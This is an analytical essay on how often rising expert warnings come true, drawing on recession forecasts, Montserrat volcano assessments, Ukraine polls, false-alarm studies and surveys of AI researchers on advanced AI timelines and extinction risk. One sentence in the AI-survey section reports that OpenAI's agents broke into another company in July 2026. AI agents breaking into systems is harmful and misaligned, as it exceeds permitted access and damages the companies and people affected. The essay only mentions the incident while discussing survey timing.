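The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the base rate at 5% and assumes that warnings still rise before 80% of events.

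| Rises in cases without an event | Chance of the event after a rise | Chance if there was no rise |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 81% | 1.1% |

Cutting false alarms from 20% to 10% raises the chance of the event after an alarm from 17% to 30%. Catching every event instead of 80% of them would raise it only to 21%. For rare events, an organiser who wants alarms to be believed gains more by setting a stricter rule for what counts as a rise, even if that means missing a few events.

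The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of waves. If the rule gives a false alarm in 5% of waves, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent waves is 40%. A reader who learns only that warnings rose at some point in the decade should therefore use the first row of the table rather than the fourth.

The base rate matters just as much, and for an event that has never happened it is partly a guess. With the original figures of 80% and 20%, a rise in the forecast increases the probability of the event from 1% to about 4% if the base rate is 1%, and from 20% to 50% if the base rate is 20%. Two people who agree on everything about the poll can still disagree widely about the danger because they compare the event with different past events. The 80% and 20% are invented, and real figures can come only from records of earlier rises.

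This calculation replaces the experts' own probability and shouldn't be combined with it. The rise multiplies the odds by four, since 80% is four times 20%. Applying that multiplier to the experts' latest figure of 30% gives 63%, but the 30% already includes the news behind the rise. Combining level and trend properly would require comparing cases in which experts reached 30% after a rise with cases in which they had been at 30% all along. If the events happened equally often in both groups, the trend would add nothing, as the benchmark implies.

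### How the cost of waiting sets the threshold

An alarm that is probably false can still justify action. Let *C* be the cost of acting now, and let *D* be the extra damage from acting a year late if the danger is real. To keep the example simple, assume that after another year everyone will know whether it is real. Acting now costs *C* in any case. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is false, and *C* + *D* if it is real. With a probability *p* that the danger is real, acting now is cheaper on average when *C* < *p*(*C* + *D*), that is, when

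*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

| Extra damage from waiting | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| None | Never, before it is certain |
| Equal to the cost of acting | 50% |
| 4 times the cost | 20% |
| 9 times the cost | 10% |
| 19 times the cost | 5% |

At 17%, acting now is justified if a year's delay would do more than 4.75 times as much damage as acting would. At 5%, before the rise, the delay had to do more than 19 times as much. The rise multiplied the odds by four, which cut the required ratio to a quarter.

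Suppose acting costs £10 million and delaying by a year does £90 million of extra damage when the danger is real. Acting on all 230 alarms in the earlier example costs £2.3 billion, of which £1.9 billion is spent on dangers that never become real. Waiting costs £100 million in each of the 40 real cases (£90 million of damage plus £10 million for acting later), or £4 billion in total. Acting on every alarm therefore saves £1.7 billion, even though about five in six alarms are false.

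This is why two organisations can read the same poll and rightly do different things. A firm whose encrypted data lose their value within a month can wait for quantum computers to get closer, since a late start would do it little harm. A health service whose records must stay secret for decades has reason to act at a much lower probability. The probability needed to justify an action also depends on the action's cost. Listing which systems use vulnerable encryption is much cheaper than replacing them, so it may be worth doing at a probability that wouldn't justify replacement.

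Another year rarely resolves the question, which weakens the case for waiting. Waiting is useful only if the next poll could change the decision. If an organisation would act next year whether the forecast rose or fell a little, waiting only adds to the expected damage.

People also shouldn't wait merely for a trend to continue. Suppose a planner would act if he put the danger at 20%, and he now puts it at 17%. He expects the next wave to raise his estimate to about 25%, and plans to act then. But if he really expects that, his estimate today should already be about 25%, for the same reason that an expert shouldn't say 20% while expecting to say 30% next year. He should either act now or accept that the next wave could just as well lower his estimate.

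## What followed earlier rises in expert warnings

Recession forecasts provide the best record of how often experts' warnings have come true, because economists publish them monthly for dozens of countries and the outcome is clear within two years. The other records cover one volcano, a few international crises and some health scares.

### How early economists foresee recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares private forecasters' average growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with actual growth. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years (12%). A recession counts as forecast if the average growth forecast for that year was below zero.

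| When economists made the forecast | Recessions foreseen | Recessions missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 | 78% |

In April of the year before a recession, economists forecast it only 3% of the time. They also seldom forecast recessions that didn't happen, and a recession forecast that early was 4.7 times as common before a recession as before an ordinary year. A forecast of growth gave almost no reassurance, since output fell in 11.4% of those cases, compared with 11.7% of all cases.

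The count understates economists' warnings, because someone who forecasts growth may still think a recession quite likely. Suppose an economist expects growth of 1%, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of two percentage points. She thinks there is a 31% chance that output will fall, far above the usual 12%, but her forecast would still count as a miss. Roughly speaking, the average forecast drops below zero only when economists think a recession is more likely than not.

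Economists lowered their forecasts much more often than they forecast a recession. In 134 of the 153 recessions (88%), the average forecast for the recession year fell between April and October of the year before. An and colleagues don't report how often forecasts fell ahead of ordinary years, so the 88% doesn't show how well a falling forecast distinguished recessions from other years. The average over all years also drifted down, so many of these reductions were probably routine. Forecasts for recession years began to depart from the usual path only around the middle of the year before.

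Extrapolating the fall in forecasts wouldn't have helped much. An and colleagues ran Nordhaus's regression, which tests whether one revision predicts the next. In ordinary years, a one-point revision between October and April was followed by another 0.35 points by the next October. In recession years the figure was 0.09, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Forecasts fell sharply between April and October of a recession year, but the size of the previous revision did little to predict how far.

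An and colleagues consider several possible reasons why economists miss recessions. Economists may lack the information, may fear for their reputations if they raise a false alarm, or may be slow to accept bad news. But they also miss booms. Even in December of a boom year, their average growth forecast was about 1.5 points too low. Fear of looking alarmist can't explain that, so An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information. Some of the pattern is unavoidable, because picking out the years with the worst growth mostly selects years in which forecasts were too high.

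The 153 recessions amount to far fewer than 153 separate tests. Forty of them happened in 2009, and 98 happened in six years (1998, 1999, 2008, 2009, 2012 and 2013). Economists who failed to foresee the global financial crisis made closer to one mistake than to forty. All five of the early hits date from 2008 or later, when some countries were already in long slumps. Greek output, for example, fell six years in a row, and forecasting the fifth fall is easier than forecasting the first.

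Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) add little independent evidence. In their April forecasts for the following year, IMF economists predicted six of the recessions and raised 14 false alarms, and their errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of private forecasters. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that, in a list of downturns that includes much smaller countries, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter by the spring of the year they happened.

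Zarnowitz, in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?*, examined ten forecasts for 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, all years in which US output fell. Only two signalled a decline. Sinclair (2020), in *Continuities and Discontinuities in Economic Forecasting*, concludes that forecasters have changed their methods since then without getting better at predicting recessions. She advises planners to expect surprises and to prepare for downturns without waiting for a clear warning.

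### Recession probabilities in 2001 and 2008

Probabilities are a fairer test than growth forecasts because they show when forecasters are worried about a fall in output but don't predict one. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each probability is the chance that US output will fall in a single quarter. The Philadelphia Fed notes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that this is not quite the chance of a recession, since output can fall for one quarter without a recession.

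The anxious index, forecasters' average estimate of the chance that US real GDP will fall in the next quarter, stood at 32% in February 2001, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*. The committee that dates US recessions later decided that one had begun in March. The warning was right, but it came only a month ahead, and most readers wouldn't have treated 32% as a forecast of recession.

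The sharpest rise around the 2008 crisis came later still. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Are We in a Recession?*, the average probability of a fall in output in the current quarter jumped to 47% in the first quarter of 2008, when the recession had already begun. In that quarter, the forecasters were still predicting growth of 0.7%. The probability eventually peaked at 94%, but it passed 50% only after the recession had begun.

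Forecasters were too pessimistic on average. Liow calculates in *Waiting nervously for the Anxious Index* that they put the chance of a fall in output in the next quarter at 19% on average over the survey's history, while output fell in only 14% of quarters. They overstated the danger in quiet times and still gave little warning of the crises. Subtracting five percentage points from every forecast to correct for this pessimism would have given readers even less warning in 2001.

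### The recession that did not come in 2023

In the last quarter of 2022 the anxious index stood at 47.2%, well above its level before the 2001 recession. The figure comes from *The Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever*, in the investors' newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, whose writers said a 2023 recession would be the most widely anticipated on record but expected only a slowdown themselves. US output grew in 2023, and no recession began.

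A forecast of 47% leaves better than even odds of growth, but newspapers treated the outcome as a humiliation for economists. Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Forecast of 47.2% | Forecast of 14%, the historical rate |
|---|---|---|
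| Output grows | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Output falls | 0.28 | 0.74 |

The forecasters put the chance of a fall in output at 47.2%. Output grew, so their score was 0.20 worse than if they had said 14%. If output had fallen, their score would have been 0.46 better. In the long run, giving the higher forecast improves the score if output falls after more than about 31% of such readings, and one quarter of growth isn't enough to show whether it does.

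The timing is evidence against the claim, made by some defenders of the forecasters, that policymakers heeded the warning and prevented the recession. The 47.2% was for the first quarter of 2023, and interest rate changes made in response to the forecasts would usually have affected spending only later. The Federal Reserve also kept raising rates until July 2023 to bring inflation down, whereas a central bank trying to prevent a recession would normally cut them. Its heavy lending to banks after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March may have prevented a worse crisis, but the failure came months after the forecasts, so the lending can't explain why output grew in the first quarter.

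Policy also doesn't excuse a forecast if the forecasters had expected it. Suppose an economist sees a 40% chance that the government will step in. She puts the chance of recession at 20% if it does and 65% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 65% = 47%

When no recession follows, she should be judged on her 20% forecast if the government stepped in and on her 65% forecast if it did nothing. The 20% looks good, but the 65% was further off than her overall 47%. An organiser who expects people to act on a poll should therefore ask for both conditional probabilities as well as the overall one.

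Even without conditional forecasts, researchers can compare the policy that forecasters expected with the policy that followed. Members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters also forecast interest rates. If rates in 2023 were at least as high as the most worried members had assumed, then looser monetary policy can't explain why the recession they expected didn't happen. Researchers need to check government spending separately in the same way. Unless interest rates were much lower or government spending much higher than forecasters assumed, the simpler explanation is that they overestimated the harm that higher interest rates would do to the economy.

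### Seventeen years of forecasts on Montserrat

Forecasts don't affect whether a volcano erupts, so researchers can score them even if everyone acts on them. The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in July 1995. In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock, killed 19 people. According to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, scientists began the first full risk assessment at a meeting in Antigua that December.

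Aspinall and Wadge (2015) report in *Risk assessment case history* that the panel then updated its assessment whenever the volcano's activity changed significantly. From 2003, a successor committee usually met every six months. The scientists kept the same method throughout so that officials could compare one assessment with the next. At each meeting they reviewed the latest measurements, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes, then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large collapse of the lava dome within a year. They considered each assessment valid only until the next significant event.

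The panel weighted its experts using the Classical Model, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions to which the organisers know the answers, giving ranges that he is 90% sure contain the true values. Over ten questions, about one true value should fall outside his ranges. If five do, his ranges are far too narrow and he gets little or no weight, because an expert who judged his own uncertainty correctly would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative. The test measures how well an expert judges his own uncertainty, which is different from the ability to foresee an eruption.

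Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the panel's probabilities with events. They used the Brier skill score, which for a single forecast is

skill = 1 − (*f* − *o*)² / (*r* − *o*)²

where *f* is the panel's probability, *r* is the probability from an uninformed baseline, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive score means that the panel came closer than the baseline. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation Case Histories*, reports positive scores for 84 of the 110 forecasts, or 76%. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 61 had positive scores. That is 81%, although he gives it as 83%. He takes the failures among the life-threatening scenarios as a sign of caution, presumably because the panel had rated some of them too likely.

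Counting positive scores is a lenient test. Suppose that the baseline is 50% and that one of ten dangerous scenarios comes true. A panel that gave each scenario 10% beats the baseline nine times out of ten, but so does a panel that gave each one 40% and so exaggerated the danger fourfold. A better test would group the forecasts by probability and check whether events followed about 10% of the 10% forecasts, 40% of the 40% forecasts, and so on.

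The 110 forecasts also concern a single eruption, which Wadge, Voight and colleagues divide into five phases of lava growth between 1995 and 2010 (*An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*). Whether lava is rising affects most of the scenarios that a panel considers at one meeting, and one-year forecasts from meetings six months apart overlap. Aspinall and Wadge also scored forecasts from assessments they had taken part in. They scored the level of each probability but did not test whether a rise from one meeting to the next tended to come before trouble.

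The evidence that the warnings saved lives is stronger than it would be for a warning that seemed to prevent a recession, because the volcanic danger still occurred. Several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have killed people if officials hadn't restricted access. By 2014 the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. However, Aspinall and Wadge admit that they can trace few if any official decisions to specific advice from the panel. The observatory on the island gave its own daily guidance, so it may deserve some of the credit.

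### Scholars' forecasts before Russia invaded Ukraine

Researchers at the College of William & Mary regularly poll international-relations scholars at US universities. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?* analyses their poll of 24 to 27 February 2014 on whether Russian forces would intervene in the crisis in Ukraine. Only 14% of 905 scholars said yes. By 28 February, Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol. Specialists in security or in Russia did slightly better than others, and scholars at the 25 leading institutions did worst.

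Scholars were more worried eight years later. In *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022), 56% of 378 scholars polled between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022 said Russia would use force against Ukraine within a year, 20% said it would not, and 24% didn't know. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

The share who warned had quadrupled, but the two figures come from separate polls. In 2014 the scholars answered a question about one crisis, and by 2022 Russia had already taken Crimea. The later question was also broad, covering any attack on Ukrainian forces or any use of force in parts of Ukraine where Russia wasn't already operating. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* objects that a scholar who expected only a limited operation could have answered yes, and that scholars weren't asked about a full-scale invasion. The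 majority was right on the question asked, but its size may overstate how many scholars foresaw the war. The poll also stayed open for more than six weeks without results by date, so the results don't show whether alarm grew during that time.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also surveys foreign-policy experts every year about possible conflicts. In November 2021, the experts rated increased fighting in eastern Ukraine as moderately likely, which put it among the top ten of thirty risks (Stares, 2022, *Conflicts to Watch in 2022*). "Moderately likely" isn't a probability, so nobody can score the forecast.

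The William & Mary polls did ask the same question twice, but about Taiwan. In the winter of 2021–22, 10.6% of scholars expected China to use force against Taiwan within a year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the share was 7.2%, according to *TRIP Snap Poll 17 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2022). A standard test of the difference gives *p* = 0.05. Question order could also have contributed, because the pollsters randomized it in the second wave and the share was 8.6% with one order and 5.7% with the other. But 34% of the scholars also said that an attack had become less likely over the past month, against 20% who said more likely, so worry probably did decline. China did not attack in the following year. This is weak evidence that scholars can tell when a danger is receding, because so few expected an attack in either wave.

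### Sea level, where the outcome is still open

Benjamin Horton and colleagues published surveys of sea-level specialists in 2014 and 2020, with forecasts for 2100 and 2300. The participants are unlikely to live to see the results. With the recession forecasts, a warning may have prevented the event it predicted. The sea-level surveys avoid this problem because the specialists gave separate forecasts for low and high greenhouse-gas emissions. If governments cut emissions and the sea rises less, readers in 2100 can still judge the low-emission forecasts.

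An organiser who wanted an earlier check could ask for forecasts of sea level in 2035 and compare them with satellite measurements. Good forecasts for 2035 would only partly support those for 2100. Most of the uncertainty about the distant future concerns how fast the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland might break up, and an expert can be wrong about that without making a noticeable error in a ten-year forecast.

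### Why lists of ignored prophets have no hit rate

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book *Warnings* (2017) describes experts who foresaw disasters and the authorities who ignored them. These stories can show how officials dismiss good advice, but not how often warnings come true, because Clarke and Eddy chose the cases after the disasters had happened.

Suppose experts in one field gave 25 warnings, experts in another gave 2,000, and 20 came true in each field. A book about the people who were right would have 20 stories to tell for either field, even though a new warning should be given an 80% chance of being right in the first field and a 1% chance in the second.

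With enough experts, someone will have predicted nearly every disaster, even if the warnings are worthless. If each of 1,000 experts has a 1% chance of warning about a given disaster for no good reason, about ten will have warned of it, and the chance that nobody did is about one in 23,000. Good Authority makes the same point about the 2014 poll, in which anyone who sees an intervention behind every crisis would have looked clairvoyant.

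To calculate a hit rate, a researcher has to collect warnings before the outcomes are known or find an archive that kept all of them. Writers sometimes instead list what people whose warnings proved right had in common, such as good data or a position outside the establishment, but this doesn't help until someone checks how many people with the same traits were wrong.

### What the European Environment Agency found on false alarms

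The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a two-volume study of health and environmental hazards, began with the same bias. Every case in the first volume, from 2001, was a danger that authorities had ignored despite early warnings. The editors had invited industry to send examples of needless precautions, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for false alarms themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation, but accepted only four as false alarms.

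The four were a vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize against a crop disease that didn't return. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. For another third, the scientific evidence was still unsettled, and the rest were ruled out for other reasons, such as no regulator having acted.

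Hansen and Tickner's figure of four out of 88, or under 5%, can't be used as a false-alarm rate for warnings, because they excluded alarms that regulators had rejected. They did this because they wanted to know how often regulators act needlessly. One excluded alarm was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have contradicted. A measure of how often warnings come true would have to count that claim as a false alarm.

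They also called an alarm false only if they had at least "high confidence" that the danger didn't exist. Assuming about 29 cases were real, 29 were unsettled and four were false, the share of false alarms among these 62 is 6% if every unsettled danger proves real, and 53% if none does. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that even the "real" group is too large. In his view, Hansen and his co-authors, in an earlier version of the study, classed uncertain risks as real without proof of harm, for example by treating assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the feared risks from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, were real. The 88 cases came from critics who were looking for overreaction, so none of these figures applies to warnings in general.

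Individual cases are more useful, particularly for telling false alarms from averted dangers. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form cancer-causing substances called nitrosamines in the body. US regulators made producers use less nitrite and add a substance that blocks the reaction. Within about a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Critics later listed the episode among the great unfounded health scares. The measurements show that the response removed much of the suspected hazard. Since nobody knows how many cancers the old recipe would have caused, the lack of a visible rise in cancer doesn't show whether the warning was right.

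Prevention is a poor explanation for why the feared swine flu epidemic never came. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Most members of the government's vaccine committee wanted to vaccinate the whole country. They had several reasons, including a theory that major epidemics came every eleven years, but all the evidence that this virus was spreading came from one army base. Of 200 million Americans, 40 million were eventually vaccinated.

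Vaccinating a fifth of the population can cut the number of people each patient infects by about a fifth. That stops an epidemic only if each patient would otherwise have infected fewer than 1.25 others, and patients with pandemic flu usually infect more than that. So the virus would probably have died out without the vaccinations.

The decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable. The programme's budget was $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of that damage, it was worth paying for when the chance of a pandemic was above about 2 to 3.5%. This calculation leaves out the harm from the campaign, which caused some deaths. One committee member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others feared that distribution would then take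 too long, but his plan would have avoided most of the harm.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The table counts an alarm as a hit only if it came before the event.

| Record | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Separate cases behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth forecasts, April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | Roughly six international downturns and some isolated national ones |
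| US recession probabilities | 2001 | 2008, when the sharpest rise came after the start | 2022 | Three, from a series that covers eight recessions |
| Montserrat | 84 of 110 forecasts beat the baseline | 26 did not, with misses and false alarms combined | See misses | One eruption with five phases |
| Scholars on Russia and Ukraine | 2022, on a broad question | 2014 | None | Two crises in one conflict |
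| Alleged over-regulation | Not comparable | Not comparable | 4 accepted out of 88 | Four, with about 29 more unsettled |
| Sea level | Open | Open | Open | None yet |

Only the first row has enough cases to estimate a rate, and even there the misses are concentrated in a few bad years. The second row has two early alarms, one of which came true. If they were a random sample of such alarms, the 95% interval for the share that come true would run from about 1% to 99%.

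## Reading ten years of surveys on the arrival of advanced AI

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything that people can. Each wave surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals, so the series is a repeated cross-section, not a panel. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 waves and compares them with the first. AI Impacts published the fourth wave in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian publication Portfolio, gives its main figures.

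The best-known result is the year by which researchers see a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asks when machines could take over every occupation.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Conferences and journals | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
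| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 6 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 6 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the last wave, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake. The results came out 21 months after the researchers answered, soon after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July 2026. The researchers had answered 19 months before the break-in.

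### The calendar and the wording

The passing of time can't explain these earlier dates, because on its own it makes them later. The averaged forecast of 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027, so perhaps 3% of the probability lay before the next wave. Researchers whose views hadn't changed would have dropped that 3% and rescaled the rest, which moves the median to the 51.5% point on the old curve. The curve rises by about one percentage point a year near its middle, so they would have answered 2048 or 2049. The actual answer was 2042, so opinion moved by about six or seven years rather than the published five.

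Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance that advanced AI has arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups count from the date of the survey, so anyone who repeats an old answer out of habit is predicting a later arrival date than before.

The forecast dates are much less trustworthy than the direction in which they move between surveys. In the 2023 wave, researchers expected machines to manage every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. It may matter that people answered the occupation question after thinking about truck drivers, surgeons and the last job that a machine would take, and that only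 the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. In 2023, respondents who gave a number of years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The result also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and takes the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the task and occupation questions and took the median, which moved the 2023 forecast from 2047 to 2073. He isn't confident that the median is better than the mean, but he is much surer that reporting a single year leaves out too much, since the middle half of the experts' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to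 60%.

These choices would distort a comparison between waves only if AI Impacts changed them, and it has kept the questions nearly identical. The dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later, so there is no clear trend before 2022.

In 2023, researchers brought their forecast for the final goal forward by 13 years, but changed their forecasts for most of the steps towards it very little. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, in both 2022 and 2023. On average, the expected date moved one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since then. Researchers may have concluded that progress would speed up after the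 early steps. They may also have been influenced by the excitement of a year that included the launch of ChatGPT and two famous open letters, since excitement would affect answers to a vague question about the distant future more than answers to a concrete question about the near future.

### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

The 2022 wave covered a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added a journal and three more conferences, two covering AI broadly and one on learning methods. If researchers at the new venues expected advanced AI sooner, the 13-year shift could reflect the change in who was surveyed rather than a change in researchers' views.

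Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing 2023 respondents from the old venues, NeurIPS and ICML, with those from the new ones. Those who had published at the old venues made up 58% of the sample, and their opinions were very similar to those of the sample as a whole. The two groups' forecasts for the automation of every occupation differed by about six years, so restricting the sample to the old venues would change the 48-year shift on that question by only about three years.

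For newcomers alone to explain the shift on the task question, they would have to expect much earlier dates than their colleagues. As a rough calculation, suppose that authors at the old venues still expected 2060 and that the dates average like ordinary numbers. For the whole sample to average 2047, the other 42% would have to expect 2029, 31 years earlier than their colleagues. Nobody would call two groups that far apart similar, so most of the 13-year shift must remain when the sample is restricted to the old venues.

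The shift is also too large for sampling error. Grace and colleagues found a difference between 2022 and 2023 with *p* = 0.0001 among the respondents who named a number of years. The sampling error for the five-year shift between 2023 and 2024 can be estimated from the spread of the answers. Individual probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of about 35 points. If the same proportion of respondents answered the task question in both waves, 1,714 people did so in 2023 and about 975 in 2024. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 1.4 points, or 1.4 years where the curve climbs by a point a year, so the five-year shift is more than three times the standard error.

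Falling response rates could explain the shift from 2023 to 2024 more easily than the one from 2022 to 2023. Between 2023 and 2024 the rate fell from 15% to 10%, as it would if a third of the people who used to reply had stopped and nothing else had changed. The average chance by 2042 rose from about 45% on the 2023 curve to 50% in 2024. If those who stopped had averaged 35%, their absence would explain the whole rise. That would put them 15 points below those who kept replying, which is a large gap but a possible one. From 2022 to 2023 the rate fell only from 17% to 15%, and the people who stopped would have needed to give probabilities below zero to explain the shift.

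Critics suspect that the sample is biased but disagree about the direction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends her own survey against the first charge by noting that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, and that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster (5%) as everyone else.

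Grace and colleagues measured some imbalances in who replied by looking up samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were slightly less likely than average to reply, and respondents who had studied there expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than other respondents did. A complete sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

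A sampling bias that stays the same from wave to wave doesn't distort the trend, but the bias in these surveys may be changing. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws names. If these researchers expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, their shrinking share of the sample has made the measured shift toward earlier dates smaller than the real one.

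The series does not compare the same people's answers over time, but there is a precedent for doing so. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey that resurveyed respondents from the 2016 wave and recruited new ones. The new respondents held similar views to those of the 2016 respondents, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060. This agrees with the AI Impacts figures from before and after it and suggests that opinion barely moved until 2022.

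### Earlier dates without a steady rise in alarm

Researchers became less worried on some measures even as they came to expect advanced AI sooner. AI Impacts asks all respondents how likely it is that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date moved 13 years earlier, the average answer fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, where it had been since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first wave, so a reader who followed only the median would have missed the decline.

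The median later made a small change look large. On a separate question, respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question, that share was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is more accurate to report that the share rose by four or five percentage points than that the estimated risk doubled.

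Alarm about the pace of AI development became stronger without becoming more widespread. The share of respondents who said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future was 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024, but the share of all respondents who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68%, 70% and 72% in later surveys, with most of the increase coming before ChatGPT existed.

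The number of researchers who warn also depends on what counts as a warning. Portfolio contrasts the 51% with another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. Both figures can be right, because a person can put the chance of a disaster at 10% and still worry more about misinformation.

### A panel that asks the same people

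The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. The institute also polls members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys whose topic usually changes each month.

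The first question repeated from the opening wave was about the importance of AI in 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale created by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity is a "technology of the century" (level 8) and agriculture is a "technology of the millennium" (level 9). Panelists answered the question in the summer of 2025 and again in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

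Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. Even if all 264 were experts, at least 75 of the original 339 experts (22%) missed one of the two waves. That is a lot to lose in nine months, and nobody knows how the missing people would have changed their answers.

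| Average level expected for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered the same question about the same year, so the rise among them can't be explained by a change in the target year or in who responded. The rise also looks too large to be due to chance. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, which suggests that individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.9. If 200 of the 264 participants were experts, the standard error of the experts' average change is 0.06, and the rise is about three times that.

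The rise is modest, though, and far from unanimous. 15% of participants went up and 11% went down by more than a point. If those percentages describe the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down, a difference that isn't significant in a sign test (*p* = 0.23). The evidence for a rise therefore comes from many small changes.

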